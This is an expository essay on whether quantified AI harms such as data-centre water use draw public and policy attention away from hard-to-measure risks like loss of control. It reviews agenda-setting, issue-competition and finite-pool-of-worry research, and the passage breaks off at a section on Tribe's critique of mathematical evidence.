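# Measurable AI harms and the attention given to hard-to-measure risks

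## The claim, its five premises and its terms

Some of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or threatens are much easier to measure than others. Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, consumed roughly 550 million gallons of water (about 2.1 billion litres) in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's consumptive use, according to *Thirst for Data*, Anderson and Stellato's survey of American state legislation on the subject. A utility can meter water use, but no instrument can measure the chance that people will lose control of an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, found that some experts think such an event implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

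One claim about AI policy is that priorities are distorted because the public, regulators and advocates put effort into harms that have been quantified, leaving less for risks that have not. The opposite and more familiar charge, common since 2023, is the *distraction claim* that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) draws attention away from AI's present harms. In both claims, attention to one set of issues reduces attention to another, so evidence about how attention moves between issues is relevant to both.

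### Five premises

Spelled out, the claim needs five premises, and each can fail on its own.

1. Attention is limited, so issues compete for it.
2. Being measured gives an issue an advantage in that competition.
3. AI's energy use, water use and bias are measurable, and loss of control is not.
4. What the measured issues gain comes at the expense of loss of control and risks like it.
5. The resulting allocation is worse than another that people could have had.

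Whether premise 1 holds depends on which agenda one examines. An *agenda* is the ranked set of issues that get attention, and its *carrying capacity* is the number of issues it can hold at one time. The media, the public and policymakers each have their own agenda. A newspaper can run a long series on water while the legislature in the same state holds hearings on something else, so a finding about one agenda may not apply to another.

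Premise 4 is a causal claim. *Crowding out* occurs when a rise in attention or resources for one issue causes a fall for another, and *crowding in* occurs when it causes a rise for another. Premise 4 could be false even if premises 1 to 3 are all true. For example, data-centre water use might displace road repair from a county's agenda rather than another AI issue, or alarm about water might make people more willing to listen to other worries about AI.

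Premise 5 is a comparative value judgement. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can accept the other four premises and see nothing wrong with the result. A person who believes loss of control gets far too little attention but rejects premise 4 has a reason to want more work on it, but no particular complaint about the work on water. Regulators face a hard choice because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

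That leaves premise 3, which sounds like plain fact and needs the most unpacking, because "measurable" covers numbers of very different quality.

### Three grades of number

A *measurable harm* is one whose size researchers can estimate from observed data with a repeatable method. A *hard-to-measure risk* is a possible harm whose probability or size nobody can estimate from past cases, because the harm is diffuse, slow or unprecedented.

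Repeatability matters more here than accuracy. In Fayette County, Georgia, the water utility found that it had not billed for water through meters serving a data-centre campus, and it later charged the developer $147,474. Gioino (2026), in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*, gives the volume as more than 29 million gallons, a figure from Politico. At the county's stated rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, the charge implies about 23 million. Someone with the meter readings and the bills could resolve the discrepancy.

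Meter readings like these are *counts from records*, the best kind of number in the AI debate, but such records can be kept secret. Google once funded a lawsuit by the city of The Dalles against a newspaper that wanted its figures, which the suit claimed were a trade secret. On-site meters also miss indirect water use, which comes from generating a data centre's electricity and making its chips. The Pacific Institute (2026) points out that indirect use is typically much larger than use on site and that reports often leave it out.

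Figures for indirect use are therefore mostly *outputs of models*, which combine some data with assumptions. Anderson and Stellato cite an estimate of 211 billion gallons for US data centres in 2023, over twelve times their direct use. Projections belong to the same grade. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that US data centres could require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if water intensity stays at its 2024 level. Projections can differ widely even when they start from the same figure. From 17.4 billion gallons of direct use in 2023, Anderson and Stellato report a projection of 32.8 billion for 2028, while Gioino, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports 38 to 73 billion.

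People rely on *expert judgement* when they have neither a record nor a model that they trust. Such judgement may be well reasoned, but it is not based on a count of cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing loss of control as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, though it also finds that researchers can increasingly study the component abilities in experiments. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100. They declined to estimate how likely any scenario was, but argued that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat for ever.

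The ranking has a precedent outside AI. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, has a scale for the pedigree of a number, with large samples of direct measurements at the top, followed by field data, modelled data, educated guesses and, at zero, crude speculation. The scale has a separate grade for how well the number fits what people want to know. That grade matters for *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for ones nobody can measure directly, because even a very well-measured number can be a poor proxy.

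Water use, for example, does harm when it leads to low pressure, a dry well or a higher bill, and that depends on how much water a place has. The City of Hillsboro (2026), also in Oregon, reported that its data centres used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's demand. The Dalles' data centres used about five times as much water, but their share of the local total was more than twenty times as large. The cause of a harm can also be disputed. Families near a Meta data centre in Georgia reported trouble with their wells, and Meta responded with a study it had commissioned that found no connection. Premise 3 is therefore right that water use is measurable, but measuring the harm from it takes at least one more step.

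### What "loss of control" covers

The first difficulty with loss of control is that sources define it differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents that definition alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that the European wording does not imply that the loss is permanent. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, including systems that operate beyond the scope their operators intended. Sources also differ on whether to include cases where people hand over control passively, by relying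 on AI for more and more decisions. The Singapore document includes these cases, while Bengio and colleagues mostly treat them separately, as risks to human autonomy.

A middle definition of *loss of control* is enough for most purposes: a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. But how measurable loss of control is depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues separate "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great difficulty) and "strict" loss of control (maximal and permanent, such as human extinction). Investigators can log deviations as they happen, but human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for the most severe outcomes, which also worry people most.

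### Risk and uncertainty

Economists have argued for a century about whether a number that isn't based on a record of past cases should be called a probability. The distinction comes from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which describes three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it, and Knight called this *a priori* probability. That method can't give the chance that a building will burn, but an insurer of many buildings can tabulate how many do, which gives a *statistical* probability. Similarly, champagne makers can treat burst bottles as an ordinary cost because a nearly constant proportion burst.

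Knight's remaining category was the *estimate*. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to tabulate, but will still estimate the odds, and even how far to trust that estimate. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such an estimate as an objective chance, even though it is a fraction between zero and one like any other probability. He reserved *risk* for what people can measure and *uncertainty* for what they cannot.

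Under this scheme, a fire insurer deals with risk, while an expert who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% is making an estimate. Knight allowed for every gradation between a uniform class of cases and a unique one, and he saw that a person's past judgements can themselves form a class. A forecaster with a good record deserves more trust than one without. But a record of forecasting AI capabilities a year ahead cannot show how much to trust the forecaster about an event with no precedent.

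Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, an economics outlet, he wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event. If he was right, a regulator can multiply the probability of losing control by the size of the loss and compare the result with the cost of water. The calculation is easy, but the result is hard to use. If one adviser puts the probability at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, their expected losses differ a thousandfold, and there is no record of past cases to settle the disagreement. Premise 3 does not require resolving the dispute over Friedman's view, because a hard-to-measure risk is one that lacks a record, whether or not it has a probability in his sense.

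### Measurable does not mean present

Debates about AI often separate present harms from future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against dividing the field of AI safety that way and would judge all work on preventing AI harms on its merits. The division is also unhelpful here because it is easy to mistake for one between measurable and hard-to-measure harms, when both present and future harms can be easy or hard to measure.

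| | Good data exist | Good data are lacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | Data centres' water and electricity use; differences in error rates between groups | Concentration of power; AI-assisted fraud |
| **Bears on the future** | Growth in computing power; length of the tasks that AI agents can complete | Loss of control; slow erosion of human influence |

Concentration of power is already under way, and parts of it can be counted, such as market shares and spending, but there is no agreed unit for the resulting influence over governments or public debate. Fraud with AI-generated content is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Loss of control is a future risk, but one ability it would require can be measured now. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled about every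 seven months since 2019. This trend is a proxy for the risk and does not give its probability.

Hard-to-measure issues can also become measurable. The Singapore document cites an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum that found talk of emotional dependence rising sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists broke the story. The harm existed before journalists noticed it, but someone had to devise a way to count it.

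The distinctions in the table affect what the claim recommends. A policy of dealing with present harms first would cover concentration of power, but one that put measured harms first might leave it out, along with loss of control.

### Why a gap in attention is not crowding out

Greater coverage of water than of loss of control does not by itself support premise 4. If a newspaper prints 100 stories on data-centre water in a year and 20 on loss of control, it might have printed the same 20 if no one had ever mentioned water. If the following year's counts are 200 and 20, the gap has grown from 80 to 180, but coverage of loss of control has not fallen. If they are 200 and 30, the increase in loss-of-control stories could be due to crowding in or to a general rise of interest in AI. If they are 200 and 12, the decrease could be due to crowding out or to a quiet year for news about loss of control.

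Crowding out is a difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened:

*effect = stories on loss of control after the rise in water coverage − stories on loss of control had water coverage not risen*

A negative result means crowding out, and a positive one means crowding in. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so researchers need a stand-in for it. The best opportunity is a jump in attention to water with a cause unrelated to loss of control, such as a drought or a billing error like the one in Fayette County. Researchers could then compare local papers in places that had the jump with papers in similar places that did not. If stories on loss of control fell from 20 to 15 in the affected places and from 20 to 18 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of three stories, the difference between the two declines. This assumes that coverage would otherwise have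 changed by the same amount in both groups. The estimate would be too small if national outlets also carried the water story to the comparison places.

Counting coverage in a single venue can also mislead. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A page count would show attention shifting from measured harms to hard-to-measure risks, the reverse of what the claim predicts. But Bengio and colleagues describe the change as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. Whether bias and environmental harm lost any attention overall depends on how those bodies cover them.

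## Whether public issues compete for limited attention

Premise 1 is that attention is scarce, so issues compete for it. A day has only 24 hours and a front page has room for only a few stories, but a dramatic event can bring in readers who had been ignoring the news, and then one issue can gain without another losing. Communication researchers and psychologists have tested the premise for decades and found plenty of competition for attention but much less for worry. In some cases, one issue has helped another.

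### Agenda-setting

*Agenda-setting* is the theory that the more coverage the news media give an issue, the more important the public thinks it is. McCombs and Shaw (1972) tested it during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on. They also measured how prominently the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town covered five issues, including foreign policy and law and order. The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories (a perfect match would be 1).

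Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about that candidate's party in 18 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that these voters were not simply echoing the candidates they liked.

McCombs and Shaw warned that these correlations did not prove that coverage changed opinion. Editors may have been following their readers, or both may have been reacting to the Vietnam War. The study also could not show that issues compete. In a ranking, one issue can move up only if another moves down, even if people have come to care more about both. To detect competition, researchers have to measure how much attention each issue gets over time.

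### Carrying capacity

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their *public arenas model*, problems compete for places in the news media and other arenas of public debate, each with a limited carrying capacity. Selection depends on drama, novelty, fit with the surrounding culture and politics, and how the organisations behind each arena work, according to the summary of the model in *Junk News Bubbles* (Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues, 2020). Severity alone does not determine which problems get attention. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another. A newspaper series may prompt a hearing, which produces more stories, until the arenas run out of room or the drama fades. Hilgartner and Bosk therefore expected problems to come in waves.

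The audience's attention is also limited. In the model, people attend first to problems that affect them directly and have only so much "surplus compassion" left for the rest. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) gives figures for limits on both airtime and public attention. An American network's evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. When surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five. Zhu accepted that new channels add airtime but doubted that they increase the number of issues the public can follow.

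The internet has since removed most limits on space. Castaldo and colleagues argue that the model still applies online, because readers' time has not grown with the number of pages. They turned it into a simulation that tracks each item's share of total attention. At every step, the simulation repeats an item's latest gain or loss, multiplied by a factor for how strongly platforms and users favour whatever is trending, and adds random noise. It then rescales all the shares so they sum to one. With a factor of 1, an item that has just risen from 10% to 12% would rise to 14% before the noise and rescaling. Items rise and fall in this simulation even when nothing changes in the outside world, because a rising item eventually runs out of attention to take. Castaldo and colleagues call their work a toy model. It assumes that total attention is fixed, so it shows what would follow from scarcity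 but does not test whether attention is scarce.

Governments can also attend to only a limited number of issues. Zhu describes interest groups raising many issues, with progressively fewer surviving on the way to government policy. He would measure the policy agenda by budgets, which he regards as zero-sum by definition, although a legislature can also raise the total. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* (2022), a study of Belgian parents, gives a historical example. A United Nations conference in 1972 called for the global environment to dominate the political agenda, but the economic crisis that began in 1973 pushed it aside. The environment returned to the global agenda only in 1987, with the Brundtland report on sustainable development. A single case cannot establish how tight the limit is, and most systematic research has looked at the media and the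 public instead of governments.

### Zhu's model of competing issues

Zhu wrote an equation that researchers can use to estimate whether issues take concern from one another. It divides the public into audiences, each preoccupied with one issue, and treats news coverage as the force that moves people between them:

*ΔP = b · Σ(M × Q) − c · Σ(N × P)*

- *P* is the share of the public that names the main issue as the country's most important problem, and *ΔP* is the change in that share over one period, such as a week.
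- *M* is the amount of coverage of the main issue.
- *Q* is the share of the public that names a competing issue.
- *N* is the amount of coverage of that competing issue.
- *b* is the rate at which coverage of the main issue recruits people from the other audiences.
- *c* is the rate at which coverage of the other issues draws people away.

Σ is the sum over all the competing issues, and every quantity on the right-hand side is from the previous period. Each term is a product because recruitment requires both news about an issue and people who are currently preoccupied with something else.

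Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that there are only two issues, loss of control and data-centre water, and that *b* and *c* are both 0.5. Loss of control has a 0.1 share of news coverage, and 5% of the public name it as the most important problem. Water has a 0.3 share of coverage, and 20% name it. The change for loss of control is:

*0.5 × (0.1 × 20) − 0.5 × (0.3 × 5) = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 percentage points*

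Concern about loss of control grows even though it gets a third as much coverage as water, because it draws from an audience of 20% while water draws from one of 5%. The gains shrink each week and stop when equal numbers of people move in each direction. Concern then has the same one-to-three ratio as coverage, so the combined 25% splits into 6.25% for loss of control and 18.75% for water.

Now suppose that coverage of water doubles to 0.6 while coverage of loss of control stays at 0.1. The ratio becomes one to six, and concern about loss of control falls towards 3.6%. Fewer people name it as the most important problem, even though newspapers cover it as much as before. In this example, water crowds out loss of control on the public agenda but not on the media agenda, so a count of news stories would miss the effect.

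This outcome follows from the choice of *b* and *c*. When the two rates are equal and positive, one issue must gain whatever the other loses. With real data, the estimated rates could be zero, meaning that coverage of one issue doesn't affect coverage of the other, or negative, meaning that coverage of one increases coverage of the other.

### The deficit, the Gulf War and the recession

Zhu estimated the rates for 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991, when the issues that most concerned Americans were the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. He measured concern with 16 national polls, and coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the evening news of three television networks.

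The deficit and the war competed as the theory predicts. Deficit news drew people from the war's audience at a recruitment rate of 0.53, and war news drew people from the deficit's audience at a rate of 0.47. Deficit news attracted people around the federal government shutdown of October 1990. War news attracted them after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the United States and its allies built up their forces in the Gulf.

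In contrast, coverage of either the deficit or the war raised concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters' frequent speculation about how both would affect the economy. Coverage of the recession appeared to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant.

Four of the six relationships had the predicted sign, and Zhu concluded from this that competition was the norm. But two of those four are the ones that were not statistically significant, so only one pair of issues clearly competed. The opinion data were also thin. Zhu had 16 polls for 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls, so at least two-thirds of the weekly figures are interpolated.

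He also acknowledged that the three issues made up only about 40% of poll answers, so people who stopped naming the deficit may have moved to an issue outside the model. He noted too that the polls give only totals for the whole public, so they cannot show whether the people who stopped naming one issue were the ones who started naming another.

In his preliminary work, he also overestimated the effect of coverage on concern by 30% to 78% when he left the competing issues out of the analysis. Studies of a single issue may therefore overestimate it too.

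### Six decades of polls

Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022) returned to the question with far more data in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*. They compiled answers from 1958 to 2020 to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the United States, and examined whether concern about different issues tended to move in opposite directions (competition) or together (cooperation). They found that the public agenda was essentially competitive and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time.

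The stability lasted through the arrival of cable television, the web and social media. If a shortage of news space had caused the competition, it should have eased as space became almost free. It did not, which fits Zhu's view that the limit lies mainly with the audience.

Peng and Zhu also found that issues involving materialist values, such as economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to cooperate.

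The poll question may have produced some of the competition. It asks for the most important problem, so people who become equally worried about a second issue may stop naming the first. Zhu noted in 1992 that critics had raised this objection to surveys that allow only one or two answers. In open-ended surveys, people name four or five issues on average, which suggests that a limit exists even without such a rule, but a looser one than the Gallup data imply.

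### When total attention grows

What people do can be a better test than what they name in a poll, because they can do more of one thing without doing less of another. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, followed users of the social network Bluesky before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. They sorted 91 million posts by subject and counted how often each user reposted posts on each subject, covering 645.5 million reposts in all.

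In number of reposts, the competition mostly disappeared. Users who reposted more about the Iran war also tended to repost more about other subjects, and many who had paid little attention to any conflict joined in. Other subjects did lose share, but some had to once the war's share rose, so the useful information is which ones lost. The table gives the average change in each subject's share of a user's reposts, in percentage points, for the 849,032 users who were active throughout.

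| Subject | First three months of the war | Following three months |
|---|---|---|
| Iran war | +2.18 | −1.73 |
| Israel–Palestine | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Russia–Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Other politics | −3.90 | −0.51 |
| Non-political | +1.50 | +2.43 |

Nearly all of the loss was in other political topics. But their share fell by more than the Iran war's share rose, and non-political posts gained as well, so the war cannot explain the whole decline. When interest in the war faded, attention shifted to non-political posts, and other political topics did not recover.

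People who were already following a conflict shifted their attention more than the averages show. Nearly half of the users whose conflict reposts had been mainly about Russia and Ukraine switched to reposting mainly about Iran within that category. Those who had focused on Israel and Palestine more often kept that interest, either as their main focus or alongside the new war.

Kalashi and colleagues caution that they measured changes around the start of the war and did not isolate its causal effect. The results still count against a strict version of premise 1, in which any attention one issue gains must be taken from others. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which people can expand their total attention for a while but give some subjects a smaller share of it.

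### A finite pool of worry, or of attention?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which states that people have limited emotional resources, so growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others. The *finite pool of attention* hypothesis predicts this trade-off only for attention. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good chance to distinguish between the two hypotheses, because a huge new threat arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to public opinion about older threats such as climate change.

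In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed all the links that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Climate tweets declined even though more people were using Twitter and wildfires in the United States were burning a larger area.

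Worry about climate change fell much less. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents still saw climate change as the bigger future threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

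Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets in the team's dataset containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced every other subject in equal proportion, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Climate change therefore lost far more than its proportional share, even allowing for pandemic tweets that did not use the word "covid". Some of the loss may instead have occurred because lockdowns stopped the mass climate protests that people had tweeted about in 2019.

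*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. These results went against co-author Weber's own hypothesis. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change.

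### How attention can fall while worry does not

Part of the explanation is that attention takes time, but people can stay worried about an issue without spending time on it. Someone who usually reads three articles about the climate each week may read none during a pandemic because they are reading about infection figures instead. They may still give a pollster the same answer as before about how serious climate change is. A rating scale also lets them give every threat five out of five. The pollster's question itself draws their attention back to climate change.

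Another possibility, known as the *affect generalisation* hypothesis, is that alarm about one threat makes people more sensitive to others. Evensen and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the British result: climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, newer or less familiar threats could still be easy to displace. Loss of control over AI may be one of them, though studies of climate opinion cannot show whether it is.

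Evidence from tweets is less favourable to the distinction. Smirnov and Hsieh found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger when COVID-19 numbers were rising, which they took as support for a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The same decline in negative emotion was strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

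The findings from tweets and surveys can both be accurate. A panel survey asks the same people twice, whether or not they have anything to say about the climate, whereas a collection of tweets includes only people who chose to post. If the most anxious users were tweeting about the virus instead, the remaining climate tweets would look calmer even if nobody's worry had changed. Panels are therefore the better guide to how worried people are, though tweets are better for studying what people express in public.

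An average can also stay stable while individual attitudes move in opposite directions. The Belgian study surveyed 634 parents in September 2019 and again from June 2020, and found no significant change in their average attitude to the environment. In the second survey, parents also said whether green measures should wait in order to save the economy. Environmental attitudes had weakened among parents who agreed and strengthened among those who disagreed. Because parents answered this question only in the second survey, the results can't show whether economic worry displaced environmental concern or whether parents who were already becoming less concerned about the environment were more willing to agree.

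War is a harsher test of the finite-pool hypothesis than a pandemic. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults conducted in autumn 2023, about 19 months into Russia's full-scale invasion. The people hit hardest by the war were more concerned about climate change than those least affected, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict. Of those who said that the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimated that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the worst-affected group.

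The survey shows that people can face a severe, immediate danger and still be concerned about a slower one, but not that the war raised concern about the climate. It was conducted only once, so there are no pre-war answers for comparison, and people who are prone to worry may rate both dangers highly. The climate question also asked about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years, which is a more immediate danger than the phrase "climate change" suggests.

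But the earlier research that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review includes studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions in Britain and the United States. The finite pool of worry hypothesis may therefore hold for only some combinations of threats. The evidence for a finite pool of attention is more consistent, which matters because people can stay worried about a risk while doing little to press politicians about it.

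### When related issues help each other

In several of these studies, one issue gained attention when another did. News of the deficit and the Gulf War increased concern about the recession. In the data that Sisco and colleagues presented in 2020, more attention to COVID-19 was associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment. On Bluesky, interest in Israel and Palestine grew with interest in Iran.

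In each case people could easily see a connection. A pandemic closes businesses, so a reporter who covers one will often mention the other, and a reader who follows one has a reason to follow both. Israel is a party to both Middle Eastern conflicts. But Kalashi and colleagues compared only one closely related conflict and one more distant one, so they present the role of relatedness as a suggestion. Sisco and colleagues also found that people's belief that COVID-19 and climate change were related did not fully explain why worry about both rose together.

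Issues can also compete for attention because they are closely related. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied news, blogs and Twitter for four months after the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014. Public debate about who was responsible centered on two competing answers, the government and the ferry's owner, and attention to one displaced attention to the other. This happened in both mainstream and social media, regardless of political leaning.

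An issue can also come to dominate the wider subject it belongs to, so growing interest in that subject does not necessarily benefit every part of it. Egan, Konisky and Mullin (2022), in *Ascendant Public Opinion*, found that US news coverage of the environment focused increasingly on climate change over three decades.

Data-centre water use and loss of control could fit either pattern. Both concern the same companies and the same rapid expansion of AI, so a reader who starts with a story about a dry well might go on to read about the AI systems running in the data centre. But if commentators present the two as rival accounts of what is really wrong with AI, the *Sewol* case suggests that one will draw attention away from the other. Experiments on AI risk narratives can show more directly which happens.

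## How being measured helps an issue gain attention

Premise 2 is that being measured helps an issue compete for attention. The possible reasons involve both how people think and how institutions work. But psychologists have found that vivid stories can move people more than figures do, so the premise could be true in a government office but not in a newsroom.

### Evaluability

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries and priced each, while two other groups each saw only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average offers:

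| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. An attribute is *easy to evaluate* if people can tell how good a value is without comparing it with another. People who see only one option rely on the attributes that are easy to evaluate. When they see a second dictionary, they can compare the numbers of entries, and this difference then outweighs the torn cover.

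The difference between the two groups that saw a single dictionary was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), although the reversal as a whole was (p < 0.001). In a related 1998 experiment by Hsee, people who each saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled cup. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues describe their replication as mostly successful in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023).

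The dictionary experiment fits premise 2 poorly, because people neglected the attribute that had a number. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) point out in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that a precise number can still be hard to evaluate. A traveller who doesn't know local prices can't tell whether $50 is a good rate for a hotel room.

They tested this by asking 294 students to rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. Students who didn't know the range of scores gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.13 and one with 1,400 points 5.84, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

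A figure for water use has the same weakness. Few readers can judge whether 550 million gallons a year is a lot for data centres, but nearly 40% of a city's consumptive use is easy to evaluate because readers know the maximum is 100%. An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of losing control of AI is easy to evaluate for the same reason, even though no record of past cases supports it. A reference point therefore makes a figure easier to evaluate, whether or not anyone measured it.

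### Numbers against words

A direct test of premise 2 has to change only whether the same information appears as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 such experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, participants chose between promoting a software engineer who was more likely to advance through the ranks and one who was more likely to stay with the company. They saw these likelihoods as percentages or in words such as "likely", with a key explaining that "likely" meant 70%.

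| What participants saw as a percentage | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Likelihood of staying only | 21.8% |

Choices were similar when both likelihoods had the same format, but when only one was given as a number, participants gave it extra weight. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. They also found it when participants chose which of two real charities would receive a dollar. In a nationally representative US sample, 56.0% chose the charity with the better financial score when that score was shown as a number and its culture score as a bar graph. When the formats were swapped, 25.9% did.

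Part of the reason is that numbers are easy to compare. In another experiment, participants chose between two public works projects, one with greater benefits and the other more efficient. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100, support for the project with greater benefits was 9.1 percentage points higher if its benefits were given as numbers than if its efficiency was. When the scores were awkward equivalents, such as 51/68, support was 5.7 points lower.

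People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to this effect. This suggests that analysts and regulators may favour figures more than the general public does, although Chang and colleagues did not test that comparison. Their participants also chose between options described on the same two attributes. A reader choosing between an article about water and one about loss of control has no such side-by-side comparison, and no agreed way to convert "loss of control" into a percentage.

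### Why officials prefer figures

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter attributed officials' preference for figures partly to their lack of authority. He argued that experts in secure positions can rely on their own judgement, while those open to outside challenge adopt strict quantitative rules. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A figure calculated by a published rule looks less like one person's opinion.

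One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made federal support for such projects depend on their benefits exceeding their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's projects, and its engineers responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating benefits. France's state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their prestigious corps had more protection from outsiders, and they left more room for discretion. If accuracy had been the only reason to adopt strict rules, the French engineers would have had just as much reason to adopt them.

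If Porter's account applies to AI, officials will find it safer to act on data centres' water use than on the risk of losing control of AI. An official who refuses a permit for a data centre can point to the capacity of the local water system, whereas one who restricts an AI model because it might escape human control has to defend a contested expert judgement against the developer's lawyers. But a few historical cases can't show how large this effect is, and Porter's account mainly explains how officials justify decisions on issues that have already reached them.

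### Tribe's case against mathematical evidence

Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, argued that numbers can distort a decision by drawing attention away from whatever has not been quantified. His article *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) was partly a response to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed that expert witnesses help jurors use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

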